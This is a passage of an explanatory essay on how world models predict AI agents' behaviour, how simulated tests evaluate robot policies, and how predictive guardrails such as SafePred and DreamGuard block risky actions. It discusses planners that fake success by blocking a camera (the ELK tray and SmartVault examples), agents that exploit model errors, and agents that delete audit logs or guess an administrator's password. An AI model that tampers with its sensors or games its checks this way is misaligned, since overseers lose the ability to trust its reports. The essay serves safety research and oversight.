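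*MOReL* (2020) describes a stricter version. A detector classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, and any unknown pair sends the rollout to a permanent "halt" state with a large penalty. MOPO's policy may take a few uncertain steps to reach a good result, whereas MOReL's learns to avoid them. MOReL would probably be the better choice for a robot moving an irreplaceable glass, provided that the detector works.

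The planner can also stay close to actions in its data. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that searches near the action the robot's usual policy would take, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Jia and colleagues went further and chose actions without the model. Their robot carried out the average of the 30 recorded movements that best matched its current position and goal, and solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When a model chose among the same 30 movements, the robot solved at most 87.

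The averaging method solved only 13 tasks when it wasn't told where the robot's hand should end up. It also solved only 3 of 64 tasks in which an agent had to cross a wall through a door, because the recorded movements went through the door at different times and their average usually missed it. A model-based search that started from the recordings solved 59. Relying on familiar data also has a more general drawback, since a robot that only repeats what people have shown it can't discover a better way to clear a table.

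### The case against heavy caution

Penalties and short rollouts have become standard for agents that learn from fixed recordings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither is always necessary. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two slot machines, but the recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time. A cautious agent plays that machine forever, even if the other pays out nine times in ten. The paper's agent tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on whichever seems better.

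They also argue that long rollouts can reduce overestimation. An estimate based on H predicted steps adds up the predicted rewards, then adds the value of the final state multiplied by γ^H. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the estimate includes 99% of any error in that final value after a one-step rollout, but only 13% after a 200-step rollout. A hallucinated value therefore distorts the estimate less at the end of a long rollout, as long as the predicted rewards along the way are accurate.

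Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and uses one for each rollout. It stops a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the training data. Many rollouts ran for hundreds of steps. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best cautious method that also uses a model.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
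| Simulated walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY beat the best previous results on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did best when the data was of poor quality or covered a moderate range of behaviour, and was weaker when the data covered a narrow range.

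Ni and colleagues' tests also show that too much caution can lower scores. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small uncertainty penalty barely changed NEUBAY's average score, but the largest penalty reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. Stopping rollouts at a much lower level of disagreement reduced the average to 22.5, because the agent then greatly overestimated its values. But a penalty nearly doubled the score on one hopping dataset.

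This is good evidence against a general rule that long rollouts are harmful, but weaker evidence that an overseer can do without caution. NEUBAY still relies on disagreement to decide when to stop, and Ni and colleagues tuned it for each dataset by its performance in the true environment, which an owner may have no safe way to do. Its scores are also averages, which can hide rare but serious failures. Trying an unknown slot machine risks only a few coins, but trying an unknown grasp could break the irreplaceable glass. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

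### When the picture is right and the result is wrong

A planner can choose a bad plan even if its model predicts perfectly. Suppose the clearing robot scores plans by how closely the final camera image will match a picture of the bare white tablecloth. In one plan, the robot puts every glass in the rack. In another, it stands a white tray in front of the camera, which takes one move and produces almost the same image. The model predicts both images correctly, so a planner that prefers shorter plans will choose the tray.

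The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, made this problem well known with its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK). Its main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI controls to protect a diamond. *Core Assumptions of ELK* explains that a planner that looks for good predicted camera views may choose actions that tamper with the cameras. A thief could take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera still showed it in place.

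A milder version of this problem appears in experiments. When Zhang and Li scored block-pushing plans by the images the plans actually produced instead of the predicted ones, the choice among the final plans barely improved. Matching the goal image was an unreliable measure of success, even though nothing was blocking the camera. But in a maze task, using the real images removed most of the error, so the error there came mainly from the model's predictions.

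Most remedies for model exploitation don't address the camera problem. Short rollouts don't help, because the robot can place the tray in one move. Uncertainty penalties may deter the robot while the model has seen few blocked cameras, but the penalty shrinks as the model gets better at predicting how the tray changes the picture. A more accurate model may even help the planner find ways to block the camera.

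Keeping the robot close to recorded behaviour is more useful, since people who demonstrate table clearing seldom cover the camera. This protects the owner only while the robot stays close to what the demonstrators showed it. A second camera helps if it can see the rack and the robot can't block it. If the planner also scores plans by the second camera's picture, a thorough enough search may find a way to spoil both views.

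ELK is an attempt to use what the model has already inferred. To predict the picture correctly, the model may need to represent the tray and the glasses behind it. According to *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the difficulty is that the predictor has learned signs of a blocked camera that people don't know to look for. One proposal, summarised by Longterm Wiki, is to train a "reporter", a second model that translates the first one's internal representations into statements people can understand. The owner could then ask it whether the glasses are in the rack.

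Training the reporter is difficult because people have to supply the correct answers, and they often judge by the camera image too. A reporter that learned to report what a person would conclude from the image would pass every test in which the image was accurate, but it would also report that the table was clear when the tray was in the way. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a reference entry last edited in January 2025, lists the problem as open. Until someone solves it, an owner who needs to know where the glasses are should check the rack in a way that the robot's planner can't influence.

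## Predicting what the agent will do before it is released

After the robot has finished, the owner can check the rack to see where the glasses are. A developer deciding whether to release the robot needs to predict where they will end up, and for kitchens that nobody has recorded. Earlier sections mostly covered how to predict what a given series of actions would do. Before release, the developer also has to predict which actions the robot will choose.

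### Running a robot inside a video model

One approach is to run the policy inside a world model instead of on a real robot. The policy receives a starting image and chooses an action, the model generates the image that should follow, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action. At the end, a person or another AI model watches the resulting video and scores it.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras, given a starting image and a series of arm positions. They then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots.

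The first comparison covered eight versions of a policy on five tabletop tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. It used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with spelling mistakes and some in other languages. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The model ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. A developer could have used it to choose among the eight policies, but not to estimate how often the chosen one would fail.

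Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar things, then built matching scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that having to pick up unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, followed by new backgrounds and then stray soft toys. The videos also showed how the policy might fail. In one, it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a familiar banana instead.

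The most useful result for an overseer came from *red teaming*, which means deliberately looking for situations where a system behaves badly. The team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, so the request alone didn't reveal whether the robot would act safely. The simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team set up these scenes with props.

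A failure reproduced on hardware is a good reason to delay a release, even if the model's success rates are wrong. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Choromanski and colleagues give examples instead of a rate, so their results don't show how many real hazards the search would miss. They also report that the model simulates contact between small objects poorly, and in one video an object appears from nowhere. Eight seconds is short for clearing a table, and *WorldOracle* found that such models become less accurate over longer runs.

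### Correlations close to 1

Two later studies report very close agreement with real results. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies inside a video model, starting from images in RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots. They generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each, which took about 100 hours on an H100 chip. A language model scored each run's progress from 0 to 5. Across the eight policies, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

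The 0–5 scale gives credit for progress made before the video goes wrong, for example when an object vanishes from the gripper. This is a sensible way to compare policies because it doesn't penalize them for the model's mistakes. But an owner can't work out from an average score of 4 how often the robot will break a glass.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, used their model, HF-WM, to predict the outcomes of six policies in 90 sessions each. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an average error of 2.41 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90.

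This result is impressive, but HF-WM received the starting image and the policy's recorded commands, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. If a robot misses a glass and reaches for it again, the recording includes the second reach, which gives the model a clue that the first one failed. The test therefore shows that HF-WM can reconstruct past runs. It is weaker evidence about a policy that has never run on a real robot, because that policy would have to choose its actions in response to generated images.

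Tu and colleagues also found that other models were less accurate on failed runs than on successful ones. They attribute this to training data that consists mostly of successes. To reduce the gap, they altered the commands in successful recordings, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and rewarded HF-WM for physically plausible results. Its accuracy was then nearly the same for successes and failures.

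### Invented successes

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a world model shows a failed run as a success. They took 240 runs by four policies in a physics simulator and gave the recorded commands to two world models, their own DreamTrue and Ctrl-World, which also appeared in *WorldOracle*. They then asked people whether each generated video showed the task succeeding.

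| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Average error in the success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

The last row makes both models look better than they are, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 runs wrong, but the overall success rate was almost unchanged because it predicted success for 12 runs that failed and failure for 11 that succeeded. These mistakes don't cancel for an overseer, since a false prediction of failure wastes some time while a false prediction of success can hide a broken glass. About 24% of the runs that Ctrl-World showed as successes actually failed.

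Li and colleagues also altered the commands in 160 real recordings and asked people to look for physically impossible interactions in the resulting videos, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. The share of videos with such defects ranged from 7.5% to 54% across four existing models. Training DreamTrue on altered commands reduced its share from 48% to 6%.

### Why a high correlation does not establish a failure rate

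Suppose a model makes mistakes at the same rates as Ctrl-World, whichever policy it is testing. It shows 18% of failures as successes and 13.5% of successes as failures. A second model never invents a failure but hides half of the real ones. With enough runs, they would give these failure rates:

| Policy | Real failure rate | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 40% |
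| B | 50% | 48% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 14% | 0.5% |

Each model's predictions fall on a rising straight line when plotted against the real rates, so both models rank the policies correctly and have a correlation of exactly 1 with those rates. But the first model predicts that policy D will fail 14 times as often as it does, and the second makes every policy look twice as reliable as it is.

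The first model is least useful for policies that rarely fail, because most of the failures it predicts for them are false. If the developer improved policy D so that it failed once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 100, the predicted failure rate would fall only from 14.2% to 13.6%. A developer who tests many policies and keeps the one with the best score also tends to pick one that the model overrates.

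*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for safety. It compared a real robot arm with a physics simulator, which calculates contact forces from equations instead of generating video. Safety rules forbade things like knocking an object over. Three policies attempted two kinds of task in familiar and altered scenes, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each of the 12 combinations.

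The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it without breaking a rule, but only 0.09 for the rate of rule-breaking. Individual unsafe behaviours still carried over. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in the simulator and on the real robot.

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is. The first finding depends on how safety is measured. The simulator ranked the policies correctly by how often they completed the task safely, but that measure depends heavily on whether a policy could do the task at all. When the simulator ranked them by rule-breaking alone, the order held in only two of six cases.

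Simulators might still be able to predict rule-breaking despite the 0.09. In 30 runs, a policy with a true violation rate of 10% could easily show anything from 0% to 20%, and noise of that size can hide a real relationship. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Still, a developer relying on a simulated violation rate would need evidence that it matches the real one, and this study provides none.

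Peng and colleagues also show why a release test should score safety and success together. Some policies that had not been trained on these tasks appeared safe in about 80% of simulated runs, but in at least half of those safe runs the robot never touched a relevant object. Trained policies broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs.

### Training and testing in the same model

Rankings can also fail if the agent was trained in the same model that is later used to evaluate it. Zhang, Wald and colleagues gave the example of a car trained and tested in a model that understates skidding. The fastest speed at which a car can take a flat bend of radius r without skidding is roughly √(μgr), where μ measures the tyres' grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the bend has a radius of 50 m and the real grip in rain is 0.4, but the model uses 0.7, the model puts the limit at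 about 67 km/h when it is really about 50 km/h.

A policy that learns in this model to finish quickly might take the bend at 65 km/h. It would pass every test in the model but skid on the real road. A policy that drove at 45 km/h would be safe on the road but rank lower in the model because it takes longer. More simulated tests would repeat the mistake, but a single drive on a wet track would probably reveal it.

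The policies in the Veo study had less opportunity to exploit the model's errors because they learned from recordings of real robots. This may partly explain why the rankings held. If a developer used Veo to train the next version of the policy, the earlier agreement would no longer be good evidence that Veo could be used to evaluate that version.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

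If a model's success rates are consistently too low, a developer can measure the difference on a small number of real trials and add it back. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*. For n scenes, they run the policy both on the robot and in the simulator, giving scores y_i and f_i. They also run it in the simulator alone on N further scenes, with scores f_j. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average is

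(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

The left-hand term is the average simulated score, and the right-hand term corrects it.

Suppose the clearing robot succeeds at 54% of 1,000 simulated tables. The company then runs both the simulator and the real robot on 50 other tables. The real robot succeeds at 30, while the simulator predicts success at 26. The difference is 4/50, or 8 points, and adding it to the 54% gives an estimated success rate of 62%.

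The company gains a more precise estimate. The 50 real trials alone would give 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the simulator and the robot disagreed on only 6 of the 50 tables, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 10 points. The correction helps only if the differences y_i − f_i vary less than the real scores do. If the simulator were right no more often than chance, the correction would add noise and the company would do better to ignore the simulator.

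In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, in 60 paired trials and hundreds of simulated ones. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method needed just over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. At a correlation of 0.59, it needed just over 20% fewer. In a third test the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulator gave no benefit. Adding more simulations stopped helping beyond a certain point, because the small number of real trials limited how precisely anyone could measure the correction.

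The savings are modest, but the approach is sound because the real trials determine how much weight the simulator's results get. The real trials must be a random sample of the situations the agent will face. If the company tests on tidy tables and customers have cluttered ones, the correction will be wrong.

The method is also much better suited to estimating averages than rare harm. If the real robot breaks a glass on 1 table in 100, 50 real trials will probably include no breakages. The correction would then contain no example of the outcome the owner cares about. To be 95% confident that the breakage rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 real trials without a breakage.

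### Predicting the result without the moves

It may be possible to predict what an agent will achieve without simulating every move, if the agent is good at reaching a known goal. The usual example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that someone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves would have to play at least as well as Stockfish. Yet anyone can predict that it will beat a human opponent. The page argues that as AI systems acting in the real world become more capable, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will be easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

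The argument is right about chess, and it supports a useful kind of forecast. An owner who has watched a skilled robot clear hundreds of tables can reasonably expect it to clear the next one, without knowing which glass it will lift first. This forecast doesn't require simulating the robot's actions step by step, so prediction errors don't accumulate.

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its goal requires knowing the goal. Stockfish's programmers built it to win, and the rules of chess define winning exactly. With a trained policy, people have to infer the goal from its behaviour. The policy in the Veo study was given an instruction about a brush but went for a banana, so a prediction based on the instruction would have been wrong.

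Greater capability makes a robot's behaviour easier to predict only to the extent that its owner knows what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the robot aims to clear the table, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it aims only to make the camera image look clear, for example by standing a tray in front of the camera. If the robot achieves its aim 70% of the time, the chance that it deliberately clears the table is 63%. If its success rate rises to 99%, that chance rises to 89%, but greater skill cannot raise it above 90%. The chance that it deliberately fakes a clear image also rises, from 7% to almost 10%.

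Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its side effects. Nobody can infer from the strength of the chess engine Stockfish whether it will keep its queen, because it will give up the queen if that helps it win. Similarly, a robot that reliably clears a table might throw away a newspaper left on it. An overseer who wants to keep the newspaper needs to predict some of the robot's actions, or at least to know that the robot's goal includes keeping it.

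### When a predictor becomes an agent

Many AI agents, including assistants based on language models, began as predictive models. A network that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move can play chess if someone carries out its predictions. But a network that predicts experts well may still perform worse than they do. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons for this, and neither goes away with a larger model or more data of the same kind.

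Earlier researchers had already identified one problem, the *auto-suggestive delusion*. Suppose an expert trader has private information about whether a share will rise or fall. The trader buys before rises, sells before falls and always makes a profit. A model trained on records of the trades, without the private information, correctly learns that the expert buys half the time, sells half the time and profits every time.

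If the model now trades by imitating the expert, it has to choose at random, so it loses money half the time. But it still predicts a profit after every trade, because it treats its own action as if the expert had chosen it. When it buys, for example, it takes the purchase as evidence that the price is about to rise, which was true only of the expert's purchases. A language model can make the same mistake. If it guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, it may then treat the guess as a fact and base later text on it.

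This might also explain some of the invented successes in video models. When an untested policy closes the gripper, the model may predict the outcome as if a skilled operator had chosen to close it.

Douglas and colleagues call the second problem *predictor-policy incoherence*. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds gives a certain reward of 1. Opening with a heart gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, whatever follows, and all other sequences give no reward. Playing three diamonds is therefore the best strategy.

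Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them open with a diamond, but only a quarter of those play the two more diamonds they need to win, so 1/8 of all players win this way. The other half open with a heart and win half the time, which is 1/4 of all players. Only one in three winners opened with a diamond. If a developer builds an agent by having the model predict what a winner would do, the agent will open with a diamond only a third of the time. It usually avoids the best opening because most of the random players who chose it failed to play the other two diamonds, although the agent would have played them.

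The remedy for both problems is to let the agent act, record what happens and retrain the model on those records. In the card game, the calculation gives:

| Agent | Chance of opening with a diamond | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| After 1 round | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| After 2 rounds | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| After 3 rounds | 4/5 | 0.90 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, in their formal setting, repeated retraining converges to the best policy, and they confirm the improvement by training small networks on simple games. They suggest that this is one reason training language models on their own outputs makes them better assistants.

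Retraining removes the trader's false confidence because the new records include losses, so the model learns to predict a profit only half the time. It still can't predict which way the price will move. For retraining to help, the records must also show real consequences. An agent retrained on videos of invented successes could become more confident in grasps that fail.

Retraining also makes earlier forecasts about the agent outdated. Someone who studied the first card player would expect it to open with a heart, but three rounds later it would usually open with a diamond. A developer who trains an agent further after testing it should test it again before release.

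### Estimating reliability over a long task

Sometimes an overseer only wants to know how likely an agent is to finish a long task. The simplest estimate assumes that every step carries the same risk of failure and that one failure ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is

S(n) = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps. For a 90% chance, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable per step.

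This is a *constant-hazard* model, where the hazard is the risk that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail at the next step. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied it to agents' results on software and research tasks, collected by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. He measured task length by the time a person would need instead of the number of steps, and found that the model fitted the results fairly well. The model implies that each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and that doubling the length squares the chance of success.

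If the hazard is constant, as the model assumes, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. In METR's original 2025 measurements, they were closer to a fifth as long, so agents failed at short tasks more often than the model predicts from their half-lives.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes 53% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if every step were 99% reliable. It succeeds half the time at about 115 steps and 80% of the time at about 25, a ratio of nearly five. A robot's owner would then learn more from knowing whether a task is easy or hard than from knowing the robot's average reliability.

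METR's main finding is that the length of tasks agents can complete is growing roughly exponentially, but this doesn't settle whether the hazard is constant. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) accept METR's measurements but note that researchers dispute how well they apply to messier real work. They also stress that the same model can complete longer tasks with better surrounding software, such as tools for memory and recovery. So a hazard rate measured with one set of tools may not apply with another. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

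*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows what a single hazard rate can miss. In this test, an agent runs a vending-machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up.

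A constant hazard would also produce breakdowns at irregular times, so their timing isn't evidence against one. The problem with assuming a constant hazard is that the risk of failure can change after the first mistake. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived may make further mistakes as a result, which raises its risk of failure. Another agent may notice the mistake and fix it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%, compared with 37% without repairs. The models in this test date from early 2025, so their failure rates are out of date, but current agents can still compound or repair mistakes.

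A developer can check the assumption of a constant hazard against the agent's records. If the hazard were 1% per step, about 96 of 1,000 runs would fail in the first 10 steps. About 366 would still be going after step 100, and about 35 of those would fail in the next 10. If only 5 fail, the surviving runs are probably the easier ones, and the constant-hazard formula underestimates success on long tasks. If 100 fail, mistakes are probably building up, and a good record on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones.

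## Blocking actions on the strength of forecast consequences

A predictive guardrail checks the forecast consequences of an agent's action against a set of rules before the agent carries it out. It is meant to stop particular failures while the agent is at work, which tests before release can't do because they only estimate how often an agent will fail.

Many guards for AI agents judge only whether an action looks harmful now, without forecasting its consequences. That is enough for an obvious danger, such as a link to a phishing site. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls such guards *reactive* and describes actions they would miss. An agent tidying a computer may delete log files, which looks harmless until someone needs them for an audit. Another agent may upgrade the system's Python to get one project running and break system services that depend on the old version.

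### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred is a guard for agents that operate a computer, and its world model is a language model. Suppose the agent that tidies a company's shared folder proposes to delete some logs. The check would go like this:

1. Before the task, a language model turns the company's safety documents into a list of policies. One might require staff to keep records for audit. SafePred adds a general policy against actions that don't serve the task.
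2. The agent proposes the deletion. The world model receives the proposal along with the task, the current screen, the agent's plan and its last few steps.
3. The world model predicts the near effect, which is that the files will disappear from the screen.
4. It also describes the later effects in words, including whether the action helps the task, obstructs later steps or does something irreversible. Here, nobody could audit the folder afterwards.
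5. It lists the policies that the action would violate and gives a risk score.
6. If the score is no higher than a threshold, 0.7 in the published examples, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes something else, which goes through the same check. The number of attempts is limited.

In one recorded case, an agent was about to guess an administrator's password by typing "password". The world model predicted that the login would probably fail and that the guess might end up in a log or script. The action scored 0.8, so SafePred blocked it, and the agent waited for the user to type the real password.

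Chen and colleagues avoided a rollout in step 4 so that errors would not accumulate. Nobody can check the states in between, as with a forecast of only the endpoint.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of tasks in desktop programs, and on WASP, in which attackers plant instructions for the agent in web pages. The reactive guard in the table is HarmonyGuard, an earlier system.

| | No guard | Reactive guard | SafePred |
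|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, followed the policies | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, followed the policies | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

Completion also rose, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the guidance agents receive after a block. On OS-Harm, the guard nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed and tripled the running time.

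The results are less impressive for delayed harm, which is the main reason to forecast. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the agent already followed the policies in 41 of them (93.2%) without any guard. SafePred raised this to all 44, so its advantage on delayed harm comes from only three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

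### DreamGuard, a cheaper design

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small recurrent network. The network summarises the run so far as a fixed-size list of numbers and predicts how a proposed action would change that list. From this prediction it calculates two scores, one for immediate harm and one for risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might leak an internal file through three steps that each look routine: finding the file, moving it to a workspace folder and creating a public link to that folder.

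DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate score exceeds one threshold, and holds it for a cautious response if its combined score exceeds another. Lin and colleagues used safe runs to set both thresholds, choosing the small share of those runs that would trigger an alarm. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 to 20 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

| Test | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
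|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The first row is the least informative about how DreamGuard would perform in a new workplace, because Lin and colleagues trained it and set its thresholds on other SafetyDrift runs. The percentages in that row also appear to come from only a few dozen runs. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, DreamGuard interrupted almost three in ten safe runs, so a company would need to recalibrate it on its own agents' work. DreamGuard also can't suggest a safer action, so a false alarm may halt the task.

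Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it caught 37.0% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 44.4% of safe ones. This is compatible with SafePred's 99% on OS-Harm, because that figure measured how an agent behaved when it could revise its actions, whereas Lin and colleagues scored warnings about recorded runs. Still, the gap suggests that a guard's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on another.

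### Forecasts as advice and as a veto

A single safety score can't show whether a guard works because its forecasts are accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) therefore separately examines how agents receive forecasts, how accurate the forecasts are and whether agents use their content. It covers seven prediction models, four of which also acted as agents in live tests.

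The live tests used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital work with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench has household tasks, such as cleaning a fan. Each agent worked first without forecasts, then with forecasts it could request or ignore, and then with the guard using forecasts to check actions and block those it classified as too risky. In the main comparison, the same model ran the agent and produced its forecasts.

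The table gives the digital results as scores out of 100. The safety score falls when an agent breaks the rules.

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
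| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

The veto made all four agents safer at digital work, but it lowered Qwen's task completion by about one point and GLM's by more than eight. Advice made two of the agents slightly less safe.

The veto was much less dependable in the household. The share of runs that Zhao and colleagues could confirm as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. It fell slightly for the other two models, though those changes could be chance. The veto also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as working without forecasts in the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household.

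Replacing the predictor didn't remove the trade-off between safety and completion. When Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the forecasts for the Qwen agent, completion still fell, and the veto raised safety by only 2.7 or 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own forecasts.

### Agents that ignore or misread forecasts

Advice has limited effect partly because agents usually don't ask for it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of digital runs and 0% to 16% of household runs. After receiving a forecast in the digital tests, they changed their next action about 90% of the time. However, the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

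*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) had reported similar behaviour in January. Nine models could simulate actions before taking them in games, navigation and robot-arm tasks. Access to the simulator lowered the average success of six models, left one unchanged and raised two by only a point or two. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered performance further. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so bad forecasts can't explain these results.

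Agents varied widely in how often they used the simulator. GPT-5 used it in 21% of these tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. On a separate set of image questions, a video generator supplied the forecasts, and several models used it less than 1% of the time. Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of forecasts. Some kept replanning without making progress, while others simulated only their first idea and took a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

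Those models are now old, so their exact rates matter less than the similar mistakes newer agents made in the November study. One agent was about to file a compliance report when it received a forecast of zero risk. It took this as approval and filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. Agents can also notice dangers without help, as when one with no forecasts switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. These individual cases can't establish how often a reassuring forecast displaces an agent's own caution, but the possibility is a reason not to treat advice as harmless.

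A guard can veto an action without the agent asking for a forecast, but the veto can fail in other ways. In one household run, an agent was going to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model's output still described the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed the action. The run failed both its safety check and its task.

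### Missing risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on recorded runs. They gave a prediction model the run up to some point and the next proposed action, and the model had to predict whether that action would break a rule and whether later actions in the recording would. The digital forecasts covered six actions, including the proposed one, and the household forecasts covered three.

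The important measure here is *recall*, the share of risky actions that the model flags. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while overall accuracy barely changed, because most actions were safe and the models kept classifying those correctly. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed fairly steady when it predicted later risks directly, and some household results recovered at the third action. Predicting the intermediate steps one by one didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, this gave higher accuracy at the sixth action but lower recall.

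Some of this decline probably comes from errors in predicting what the agent will do, rather than what its actions will cause. Suppose an agent is drafting a public summary that contains customers' names. To flag the publication two actions in advance, the model has to predict whether the agent will remove the names first, as well as how the environment will respond.

Checking again just before publication would avoid much of that guesswork. But that check would come too late if an agent had already done the damage, such as by deleting the logs. The test with recorded runs doesn't measure how well models predict that kind of harm, because each label shows whether a particular action broke a rule, not whether its effects appeared later.

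### What happens when the forecasts are scrambled

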